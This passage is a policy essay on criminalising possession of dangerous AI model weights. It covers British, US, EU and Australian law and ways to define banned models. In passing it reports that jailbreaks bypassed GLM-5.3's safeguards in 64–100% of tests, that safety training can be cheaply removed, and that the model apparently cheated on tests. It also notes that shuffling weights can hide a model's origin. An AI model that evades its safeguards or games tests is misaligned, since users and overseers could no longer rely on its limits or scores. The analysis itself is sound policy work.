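# Could Making It a Crime to Possess Dangerous AI Model Weights Work?

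## What is a possession offence, and why apply one to model weights?

A possession offence is the crime of having a prohibited thing under one's control, whether or not one does any harm with it. Many countries criminalise possessing certain drugs and weapons, as well as images of child sexual abuse, and some criminalise possessing hacking tools. An AI equivalent would make it a crime to hold the files of certain dangerous models. The closest existing law is probably a British offence aimed at AI image generators that produce child abuse material.

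### What there is to possess

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer produces them by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as capturing what the model has learned. Training is slow and expensive, but anyone with the finished file of weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training or asking the developer's permission.

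Developers release models in two main ways. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse some requests, keep records and cut off people who abuse the service. Those customers never hold the weights, so they could not commit a possession offence even if they misused the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues prefer that term to "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code.

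People who have the weights can also change them. A fine-tune is a version of a model that someone has trained further, often cheaply, to add an ability or remove a safeguard. It is one kind of derivative, which is any model made from another's weights. Other derivatives include mergers of two models, compressed copies, and small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour when loaded alongside it. Distillation, by contrast, means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up the same abilities, without using the other model's weights.

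The files are large but manageable. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights fills about 2 terabytes. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, with some loss of quality, the same model fills about 500 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer it in a little over an hour. The leading open-weight model in late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It would fill about 6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits.

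Running such a model well is harder than copying it. The weights have to sit in fast memory, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of it. Even the compressed one-trillion-parameter model would need at least seven of those chips for its weights alone, which in practice means a whole server, and the uncompressed version would need 25. Some people therefore think it would be better to control the hardware than the file. But people can rent servers by the hour, and smaller models catch up. Epoch AI, which published *Open-weight models*, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models, the most capable of the day, within a year or less.

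### The parts of the offence

A prosecutor in a possession case has to prove that the thing was prohibited, that the accused controlled it, and usually that the accused knew something about it. Many offences add another element, such as a criminal purpose or the lack of a licence.

Possession can be actual or constructive. Actual possession means having the thing on one's person or within reach, like a drive in a coat pocket or a file on one's own laptop. Constructive possession means having the power and the intention to control a thing that is somewhere else. A person who rents storage in a data centre and can use a password to download or delete the weights has constructive possession of them. Two people who share the password may both possess the same file. Constructive possession would matter a great deal for weights, since few people keep a server at home.

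Knowledge is part of mens rea, the mental element of a crime, which covers what the accused must have known, intended or suspected. Without a mental element, a person could be guilty of possession because a stranger slipped drugs into their bag. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for US criminal law, therefore counts possession as an act only if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or had known they controlled it for long enough to get rid of it. Legislatures sometimes weaken this requirement through strict liability, where the prosecutor need not prove knowledge or fault about some element of the offence, or through a reverse burden, where the accused must prove a defence, such as not knowing what the thing was.

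The further element largely determines who risks conviction. In drug law, simple possession covers anyone who knowingly has the drug, while possession with intent to supply covers only people who plan to pass it on, and usually carries a heavier sentence. A law on weights could similarly forbid possession of a given file by anyone, by anyone without authorisation, or only by people who intend to commit a crime with it.

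Possession also differs from the related offences of making, supplying and using. Making would mean training or fine-tuning the model, supplying would mean uploading it or handing over a copy, and using would mean running it, for example to hack into a bank. Those are acts done at a particular time, whereas possession continues, so someone who downloaded a file lawfully can become an offender by failing to delete it once a ban takes effect.

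### Three different targets

"Dangerous weights" could mean at least three things, and an offence that suits one of them may be hopeless for another.

Stolen closed weights are files that a developer kept private and that someone, such as a hacker, an employee or a foreign intelligence service, took without permission. Hardly anyone outside the company would have an innocent reason to hold them. Such theft is still largely hypothetical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. There have been less serious leaks. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights, which had been shared only with approved researchers, on the forum 4chan, and in early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral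 model. Both leaks came from people who already had access, and neither involved the most capable model of its day.

US officials do allege large-scale distillation. In a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of a second House committee write that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. That may well be unlawful, but it does not involve taking weights, so an offence of possessing stolen weights would not cover it.

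Published weights judged too dangerous are files that a developer released openly and that a government later decides people should not have, or should have only with permission. The holders got the files legally, often from a well-known website, and there may be a great many of them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Most of those models are far less capable than frontier models.

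Fine-tunes made for a criminal purpose are versions of a model that somebody has trained to do something illegal, such as writing malware or committing fraud. The underlying model may be harmless and legal to own, and the criminal part may be only a small add-on file. A missing safeguard is not enough to show a criminal purpose. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

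### Open models in late 2026

The stakes depend on what people can already download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index of abilities. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, which suggests that public scores may overstate the abilities of open models.

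The gap looks somewhat wider in hacking, the ability that currently worries governments most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cybersecurity skills and found that the best open model matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

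The best open model on Barry's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Zhipu would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. After the release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

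In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to its own Claude Mythos Preview because it had the same ability to build exploits.

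Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, so it helps that others have tested GLM-5.3 too. The security firm Irregular set it 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It never completed the other ten, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leading models. In separate tests of spotting planted flaws in open-source code, Irregular found that about 80% of the successful runs it examined drew on code the model had memorised, so scores on such tests probably overstate its skill with unfamiliar software.

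GLM-5.3 will soon be superseded. On 23 November Zhipu opened its successor, GLM-5.4, to subscribers, and the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) that the company plans to publish that model's weights too.

These gaps set a rough upper limit on what a law against holding stolen weights could achieve. Even if it kept a stolen frontier model entirely out of criminal hands, a model of similar ability would be free to download after perhaps three to ten months. That delay could still be worth having, since defenders can use the time to repair software. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

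### The case for an offence

The best argument for punishing holders is that, once a file is public, only a rule that binds them can reach the copies they already have. A developer cannot recall published weights. The House chairmen observe that a person can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose where it came from. A government can fine the developer and order websites to take the file down, but neither step removes copies already downloaded. However, seizing one copy of a file leaves all the others in place, whereas seizing a kilogram of heroin reduces the supply. The benefit would therefore have to come mostly from people who delete the file, or never download it, because they fear punishment.

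Safeguards built into the model do not solve this problem, because whoever holds the weights can remove them. The House chairmen put the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer can instead try to leave out the dangerous ability. Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even so, the model scored 64% on an independent index of cybersecurity skills, compared with 41% for its predecessor, according to Franzen's figures. Moonshot also acted voluntarily, and other developers need not do the same.

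Speed is another reason to criminalise possession. Criminal law mostly punishes people after the event, which is a poor remedy if one person with a capable model can do enormous damage before anyone identifies them. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In South Korea, intruders breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026, and the House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An offence that lets police intervene at possession could, in principle, stop some attacks of this sort before they begin, though it is hard to say how many. Özcan and colleagues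 acknowledged in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

The last argument is that possession is easier to prove than an attempt or a conspiracy. To prove either of those, a prosecutor must show what the accused intended, along with a real step towards the crime or an agreement with somebody else to commit it. Such plans leave little trace until late, whereas an investigator can check whether a file is on a drive and compare it with a known copy. Possessing stolen closed weights is strong evidence of wrongdoing, because there are few honest ways to get them, but many people have ordinary reasons to possess published weights, so having those proves very little. The House chairmen found that businesses from startups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because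 they are cheap, adaptable and good. Security teams also want the most capable hacking models, so that they can find flaws before attackers do.

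## Is it already a crime to hold some model weights?

In some cases it is. Under US federal law, holding stolen weights is a crime if the holder knows they were stolen and intends someone other than the owner to profit. Britain has passed a law making it a crime to possess AI models made to produce child abuse images, and Tennessee passed a similar one in 2025. No comparable law seems to exist for published weights that a government merely considers too dangerous, although some news reports in early 2025 gave the impression that a US senator had proposed one.

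### Britain's offence for image models

British law has long made it a crime to possess child abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs, but it did not cover possessing a model trained to produce them. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that tracks down such material, found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

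Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills this gap by adding section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It becomes an offence to make or adapt a thing for producing child abuse images or for helping somebody to produce them, and to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are information in electronic form, so the definition covers a complete model, a compressed copy and a small add-on file, even though the section doesn't refer to AI. The word "service" extends the offence to a website that generates images for its customers without handing over any weights. The site's operator supplies the service. The customers presumably don't possess it, but they would commit the older offence of making an indecent image if they used it.

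The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders' register. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. The offence also covers acts by British nationals and companies abroad. The following sections of the legislation create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, though the Scottish version is slightly narrower because it leaves out drawings and other images that do not look like photographs.

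Section 46A does not require the prosecutor to prove that the accused knew what the file was. An accused who possessed or supplied it has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was an image-generator. This is a reverse burden, and its fairness is debatable. A person charged with possession also has a defence if they prove that someone sent them the file without being asked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence is available to someone charged with making or adapting the model.

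Other defences protect officials and investigators. A person has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. Members of the intelligence agencies have a defence for their agencies' work. Staff of the communications regulator Ofcom, and people assisting it, have a defence for its online safety work.

There is no general defence of having a good reason to possess a model. This is surprising because the same Act creates a Scottish offence of possessing written advice on abusing children, and someone accused of that offence may prove a "legitimate reason" for having the material. An academic who studies online abuse could use that defence if charged over a manual, but if charged over a model they would have to argue that their research counts as preventing crime, which a court might or might not accept.

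Safety testers have a similar problem. The obvious way to test whether a model can make abuse images is to ask it for one, and if it produces one, the tester has made an illegal image. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records an acknowledgement in the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for this. The bill already let ministers authorise tests for child abuse images. Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) explained that a wider power would replace it, covering advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. The government told Parliament in a memorandum that the power was for organisations with a legitimate need to test or investigate technologies "such as CSA image-generators".

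This safe harbour covers only people the government has approved. Ministers must first make regulations, then authorise particular testers and set conditions for them. A university laboratory cannot decide for itself that it qualifies. Requiring authorisation may be sensible for abuse imagery, which few people need to handle, but it would be a much bigger restriction for models good at hacking, which security companies use every day.

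The law is more lenient towards websites that store files for their users. An internet service provider does not commit the offence by hosting a user's file if it did not know at the time that the file was an image-generator, and if it promptly removes the file or blocks access after finding out. Hugging Face, for example, would not have to inspect every model before hosting it, but it would have to act quickly once somebody reported one. Separate protections cover companies that only carry data across a network and those that keep temporary copies to speed up delivery.

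### Would a general image model count?

Many general image models can produce abuse images, particularly after a user removes their filters. Section 46A applies only if somebody made or adapted the thing *for* that use, so a model's ability to produce such images is probably not enough.

The wording closely resembles the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon as an article that someone has made or adapted for causing injury, or that the carrier intends to use to cause injury. English courts treat a flick knife as made for injury, and a deliberately broken bottle can count as adapted for it. A kitchen knife counts only if the carrier means to hurt someone with it. If courts read section 46A in the same way, a general image model is like the kitchen knife, but section 46A doesn't mention the holder's intentions. A person who downloads an unmodified general model in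 order to make abuse images would therefore probably not be guilty of possessing an image-generator, though they would be guilty of another offence as soon as they made an image.

Training data alone would not settle whether a model is illegal to hold either. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images among those listed in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of links that developers had used to train popular image models. Those developers had trained partly on abuse images, apparently without knowing it, but they had not made their models to produce more.

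The hard cases are fine-tunes with a lawful use. Someone might train an add-on file to reproduce a child's face for a family storybook, and someone else might train an almost identical file to make abuse images of the same child. Since the offence includes things made to *facilitate* the creation of abuse images, the second file would probably be illegal even though it does nothing without a separate general model. A prosecutor could tell the two files apart by the training images, the maker's messages or an advertisement, but probably not by the weights. A model adapted for adult pornography raises a similar difficulty if it also produces abuse images readily.

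The Home Office has promised in a factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says it is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse material. But "specifically" does not appear in section 46A, and a court would apply the Act, not the factsheet. The promise probably still holds for ordinary developers because of the purpose test.

Nobody could have been charged under section 46A before late August 2026, because section 72 was still not in force on 25 August. The Act leaves most start dates to ministers, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Once section 72 is in force, people who already hold such a model will have to get rid of it, because the section has no exception for models they had before.

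The same Act treats "nudification" tools, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, differently. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply these tools as crimes, but not possessing them. Police already have guidance on those offences in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Parliament therefore reserved the possession offence for the worst category of image tool, even though nudification tools also have almost no innocent use.

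### Similar measures elsewhere

Tennessee's law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or technology "specifically designed" to create or help create AI-generated child abuse material. Possession is a Class E felony, the lowest felony grade, and carries one to six years in prison. The penalties for production and distribution are heavier.

Tennessee's offence differs from the British one in two important ways. Prosecutors in Tennessee must prove knowledge, whereas in Britain it is up to the defendant to prove ignorance. Tennessee's "specifically designed" is also narrower, at least on its face, than Britain's "made or adapted". A defendant in Tennessee might argue that the original developer designed the model for ordinary pictures and that a later user only adjusted it. A court might well answer that the fine-tune is software with its own designer, but the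 British word "adapted" rules out the argument altogether.

The European Union has been revising its directive on child sexual abuse since the European Commission proposed a new version in February 2024. The directive would not create offences itself, but would tell member states what their criminal laws must contain. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to include an offence covering AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse crimes. The word "primarily" would give the holder of a mixed-use model a better defence than the British wording does. The Council, which represents national governments, had left out such an offence when it agreed its position in December 2024, and the two institutions have to settle on one text. The IWF was still urging the EU to act in 2026, after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

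Australia's main proposal came from Kate Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, in July 2025. Her bill would make it a crime to use a "carriage service", which includes the internet, to download, access or supply technology designed to create child abuse material. A separate offence would cover collecting or distributing data to train such technology. The maximum sentence would be 15 years, three times the British maximum. Bills from independents rarely pass in Australia without government support.

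Chaney's bill targets downloading and access more than possession. Australia's federal parliament has power over communications but no general power over crime, which is often why federal offences there mention a carriage service. A person who received a model on a USB stick and never put it online might therefore fall outside the federal offence, though state law could still apply.

### Fine-tunes for fraud and hacking

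None of these measures covers a language model that somebody has fine-tuned to write scam messages or malware, but in England a holder might already be guilty under older laws. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess or control any article for use in fraud, including electronic programs and data. A model fine-tuned to write fake bank emails would seem to qualify. The prosecutor would have to prove that the holder intended somebody to use it for fraud, though not necessarily a particular fraud.

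The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence for hacking, though it covers *obtaining* a program or data with the intention of using it to break into computers, and the maximum sentence is two years. Neither Act depends on how the model was built or how capable it is, so a fraudster with an unmodified chatbot on a laptop could be guilty while a security researcher with a specialised hacking model is not. For this target, Britain may need little new law. A special offence for fine-tunes would mainly help where a prosecutor can show what a model was built for but not what its holder meant to do with it.

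### Stolen weights

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences that apply to people who hold stolen files. One of them, section 1832(a)(3) of title 18 of the US Code, covers anyone who "receives, buys, or possesses" a trade secret knowing it was stolen or obtained without authorisation. The maximum prison sentence for an individual is ten years.

Besides knowingly possessing the secret, the holder must intend to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. Section 1831 also covers knowing possession, but instead of these commercial elements it requires the holder to intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agents. It raises the maximum prison sentence to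 15 years.

Closed weights fit the definition of a trade secret well. The definition covers any technical information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A frontier model costs a great deal to train, and a competitor with the weights could immediately sell access to the same model. The commerce requirement might once have excluded a model that a developer used only internally. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading code, partly because the bank never intended to sell the system. Congress widened the wording later that year.

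The closest AI prosecution so far is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Ding copied material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models, but contained no frontier model weights. While still working at Google, Ding also founded an AI company in China and sought investors for it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

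Besides showing that Ding had the files, the prosecutors had to identify specific trade secrets and show that Google had protected them. The defence argued that the documents were hardly secret, since thousands of employees could open them. The prosecutors also needed evidence of Ding's purpose, which they found in his dealings with investors and in an application to a Chinese government talent programme. An AI company whose weights were stolen could face a similar argument about its internal security.

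Ding was also easier to prosecute than a later holder would be, because he had taken the files himself and plainly knew where they came from. A thief might instead sell a frontier model to a broker, who renames it and sells it to a small company as an unreleased research model. The company might suspect that the model was stolen, but section 1832 requires knowledge. A prosecutor would need evidence that the company knew, such as messages or an implausibly low price.

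The required purpose creates a more serious gap, because it excludes some of the people who matter most for preventing catastrophic misuse. Congress wrote section 1832 to protect businesses, and it requires intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, however dangerous the secret is. A criminal who uses stolen weights to rob banks probably intends an economic benefit, though a defence lawyer could dispute whether it comes from converting the secret. A terrorist group that wants a model's help with a biological weapon may have no economic purpose. The same may be true of a hobbyist who keeps a copy out of curiosity and might later lose it to someone more dangerous. Section 1831 would help only if a foreign government were involved.

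Trade secret law also weakens once the weights become public, because generally known information is not a trade secret, even if a thief published it. But a leak does not end protection immediately. In 2004, parts of the source code for two versions of Microsoft Windows leaked onto the internet. William Genovese had no part in the leak, but he offered copies for sale on his website, and an investigator and an undercover FBI agent each bought one for $20. Genovese argued that the code was no longer secret. The judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that protection lasts until the information becomes generally known or easy to get by proper means. Genovese was later sentenced to two years in prison.

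A California appeals court reached the opposite result that same year over DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. So many people had already copied and reposted it that the court refused to treat it as a protected secret. Leaked frontier weights might at first count as a secret, like the Windows code, but thousands of people would try to download them, so within days they might be as widely copied as DeCSS and lose that status. The possession offence would then no longer apply, just as the number of holders, and with it the danger, was growing fastest. People who had taken or distributed the weights earlier would still be liable.

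The two earlier leaks also suggest that owners will not always want a prosecution. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent copyright notices to have some copies taken down. When the leaked Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, commented there that the uploader might consider giving credit. A company may react less calmly to the loss of a frontier model, but enforcing a trade secrets law will always depend heavily on the owner's help.

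Britain has an equivalent for state-backed theft. The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain, copy, record or retain a trade secret without authorisation, if the person knows or ought to know that they lack it and the conduct has the necessary link to a foreign power. The maximum sentence is 14 years. "Retain" means much the same as "possess", and "ought to know" is easier to prove than the knowledge that American prosecutors must show. But the British offence does not apply to criminals with no foreign backing, and it too covers only information that is not generally known.

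### Published weights and the Hawley bill

On 29 January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. DeepSeek had released its R1 model nine days earlier, and the release had just cut the market value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars. The news site 404 Media reported that Hawley was proposing jail for people who download DeepSeek.

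That was a fair warning about what the bill might do, but the bill didn't create a possession offence. The relevant clause would prohibit importing into the United States AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. The bill borrowed its penalties from export-control law, under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. "Wilful" here generally means that the person knew their conduct was unlawful, so an American who had never heard of the ban would have a defence.

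Downloading DeepSeek's weights from a server in China after the ban took effect would probably count as importing them. But someone who had downloaded them a month earlier could keep, run and fine-tune them, because the import came before the ban. If that person then gave a copy to a neighbour, the neighbour would not have imported anything. It is unclear whether an American would be importing the weights by downloading them from Hugging Face after somebody else had brought them to a server in Virginia. The bill did not define importation in a way that would settle this, and it can be hard for users to find out what physical route a download took.

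The ban also had little to do with how dangerous a model was. It would have covered a small Chinese translation model as fully as DeepSeek's best model, and arguably Chinese research papers too, since it extended to intellectual property. It would not have covered an open-weight model from France or the United States that was as capable as DeepSeek's best. A government worried about dependence on China might accept that, but one worried about hacking or biological weapons would be banning many harmless files and missing some harmful ones.

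Hawley's bill has not left committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In the meantime, governments have taken much milder measures against DeepSeek. Texas barred the company's app from state-owned devices two days after Hawley introduced his bill, and New York and Virginia soon adopted similar rules. These rules cover only government equipment, so a state employee would not break them by downloading the weights onto a personal computer at home.

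## How could a law say which weights are forbidden?

The best definition depends on which weights the law targets. For stolen weights, and for published weights judged too dangerous, a list of named models and their derivatives would probably work best, although it can be hard to prove that one model descends from another. For criminal fine-tunes, a test of purpose fits better. A list of exact files would be trivial to evade, and thresholds of training compute or tested ability are better for deciding which models to examine than which to ban.

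### Exact files

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. A common kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whether the file is an email or a 6-terabyte model. Two different files practically never share a hash, so a match is excellent evidence that the file on a suspect's drive is the listed one. People can also check their own files against a public list of hashes.

But any change to the file, however small, produces a completely different hash. Many weights files begin with a header describing their contents, and adding one word there changes the hash without altering the model. Compressing the model, fine-tuning it briefly or splitting the file in two also changes the hash. People do these things for ordinary reasons, so many of the copies in circulation would soon no longer match the list, even if nobody were trying to evade it. A hash list would mainly catch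 people who kept a stolen file exactly as they received it.

### Named models and their derivatives

A law could instead forbid, for example, "GLM-5.3 and any model made from its weights". That would cover compressed, merged and fine-tuned copies, but a prosecutor would have to prove where the accused's file came from. Labels are little help, because uploaders often don't state a model's parent (the model it was made from), and nobody verifies the parents they do state. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million and cites earlier research that found no stated parent for more than 60% of models there.

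Researchers are developing fingerprints, which identify a model's parent from traces that training leaves in the model. Developers can also embed a mark before release, but *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) warns that such marks may make the model worse and may not survive fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six fingerprinting methods on seven families of models, testing most of the methods on 98 pairs of related models and 672 pairs of unrelated ones.

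Two methods that compare the weights directly recognised 92% and 94% of the related pairs and never matched an unrelated pair. Three others that compare the models' internal activity on the same prompts found every related pair, but they also wrongly matched 71%, 98% and 100% of the unrelated ones, probably because models trained on similar text come to process it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues' own method, which uses how the activity changes from one layer to the next, made no mistakes.

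Zero errors in 672 pairs is still weak support for a criminal conviction. By a standard rule of thumb, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.45% (3 divided by 672). At that rate, a search of 2.9 million repositories for one banned model could wrongly flag about 13,000 of them. The uncertainty is greater than the rule suggests because the pairs reuse the same few models.

How well the signal survives depends heavily on the method. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 counts as related, one of the direct comparisons scored 0.998 after further training on 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but only 0.53 after 500 billion. It scored between 0.02 and 0.03 when developers had pruned the model, cutting out parts to make it smaller. Tang and colleagues' method stayed above 0.999 after further training and above 0.88 after pruning. It scored lower on merged models, but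 still well above 0.5.

Compression can also make a copy harder to identify. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the tokens that different models favour. After 4-bit compression, a model's similarity to its original was 0.82 to 0.85, barely above the highest score between two different models, 0.81. Models trained separately on identical data also resembled each other more than fine-tunes of the same base model did. That would be a serious flaw in court, because training on the same data doesn't make one model a copy of another.

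Some holders will try to hide a model's origin, for example by shuffling its internal units, which moves the numbers within the file without changing how the model behaves. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a full shuffle pushed the score from one direct comparison below 0.1, but the other five methods withstood it. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal patterns behind a model's refusals to identify the parents of 76 derivatives with high accuracy. That signal weakens when someone breaks the model's safety training, which criminals will often do.

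Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is cautious enough to be useful to investigators. It samples a few hundred megabytes of a model in about two minutes, and in a small test it found the right parent for all 13 derivatives with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged, in one case getting each parent's share right to within about one percentage point. But it found no match for a model whose makers had extended it from 32 layers to 48, and it only reports that weights are "statistically consistent" with descent. Such a finding might justify a search warrant, but a conviction should require further evidence, such as download records or messages. For stolen weights, the developer could give police a fingerprint for comparison without handing over the model, since Tang and colleagues' fingerprints take up less than a third of a megabyte.

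Even perfect proof that a model derives from a banned one would not show that it is dangerous. Someone might prune a banned model until it can do little more than summarise emails, or merge a small share of it into a harmless one. A legislature could exempt harmless derivatives, but then a court would have to decide what counts as harmless. A definition based on descent would also miss distilled models, which contain none of the banned model's weights.

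### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because developers can estimate it in advance, and 10^26 operations has been a popular threshold. But training compute is now a poor proxy for ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) writes in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this count includes the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

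Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The lower threshold would also catch more and more ordinary models. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI notes that regulators must either cope with such numbers or keep raising the threshold, but raising it would let through more of the efficient models.

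Compute is also a poorer measure than it used to be of what developers do after the initial training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and training models to reason. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

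A more basic objection to using training compute to define a possession offence is that the holder cannot look it up. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token of training text. The file shows how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens its developer used, and developers usually keep their compute figures secret. Two files of the same size could therefore fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute to select models for further testing, and compute is still useful for that, provided regulators have other ways to spot efficient models.

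### Tested ability

A law could ban models that pass a particular test, such as building a working exploit without human help. This definition comes closest to the danger itself, and it would cover distilled copies regardless of which model they came from. It is also the hardest for an ordinary person to apply, because testing a large model takes a server and specialist skills, and the holder would have to possess the model to find out whether possessing it was legal.

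Scores depend on the test's conditions too. Whether GLM-5.3 "can" carry out Irregular's simulated attacks, for instance, depends partly on how many attempts are counted. Better software around a model, or more computing time, can raise its score, so a file could become illegal even though its weights haven't changed. A model with a low score may still be dangerous, since cheap fine-tuning might restore an ability that the developer had removed. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks also become too easy within years or even months.

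A government agency could do most of this work by testing models and publishing a list of those that fail. People would then have to check the list instead of running tests themselves. The agency would list a model because of its abilities, and the crime would be possessing a listed model.

### Purpose
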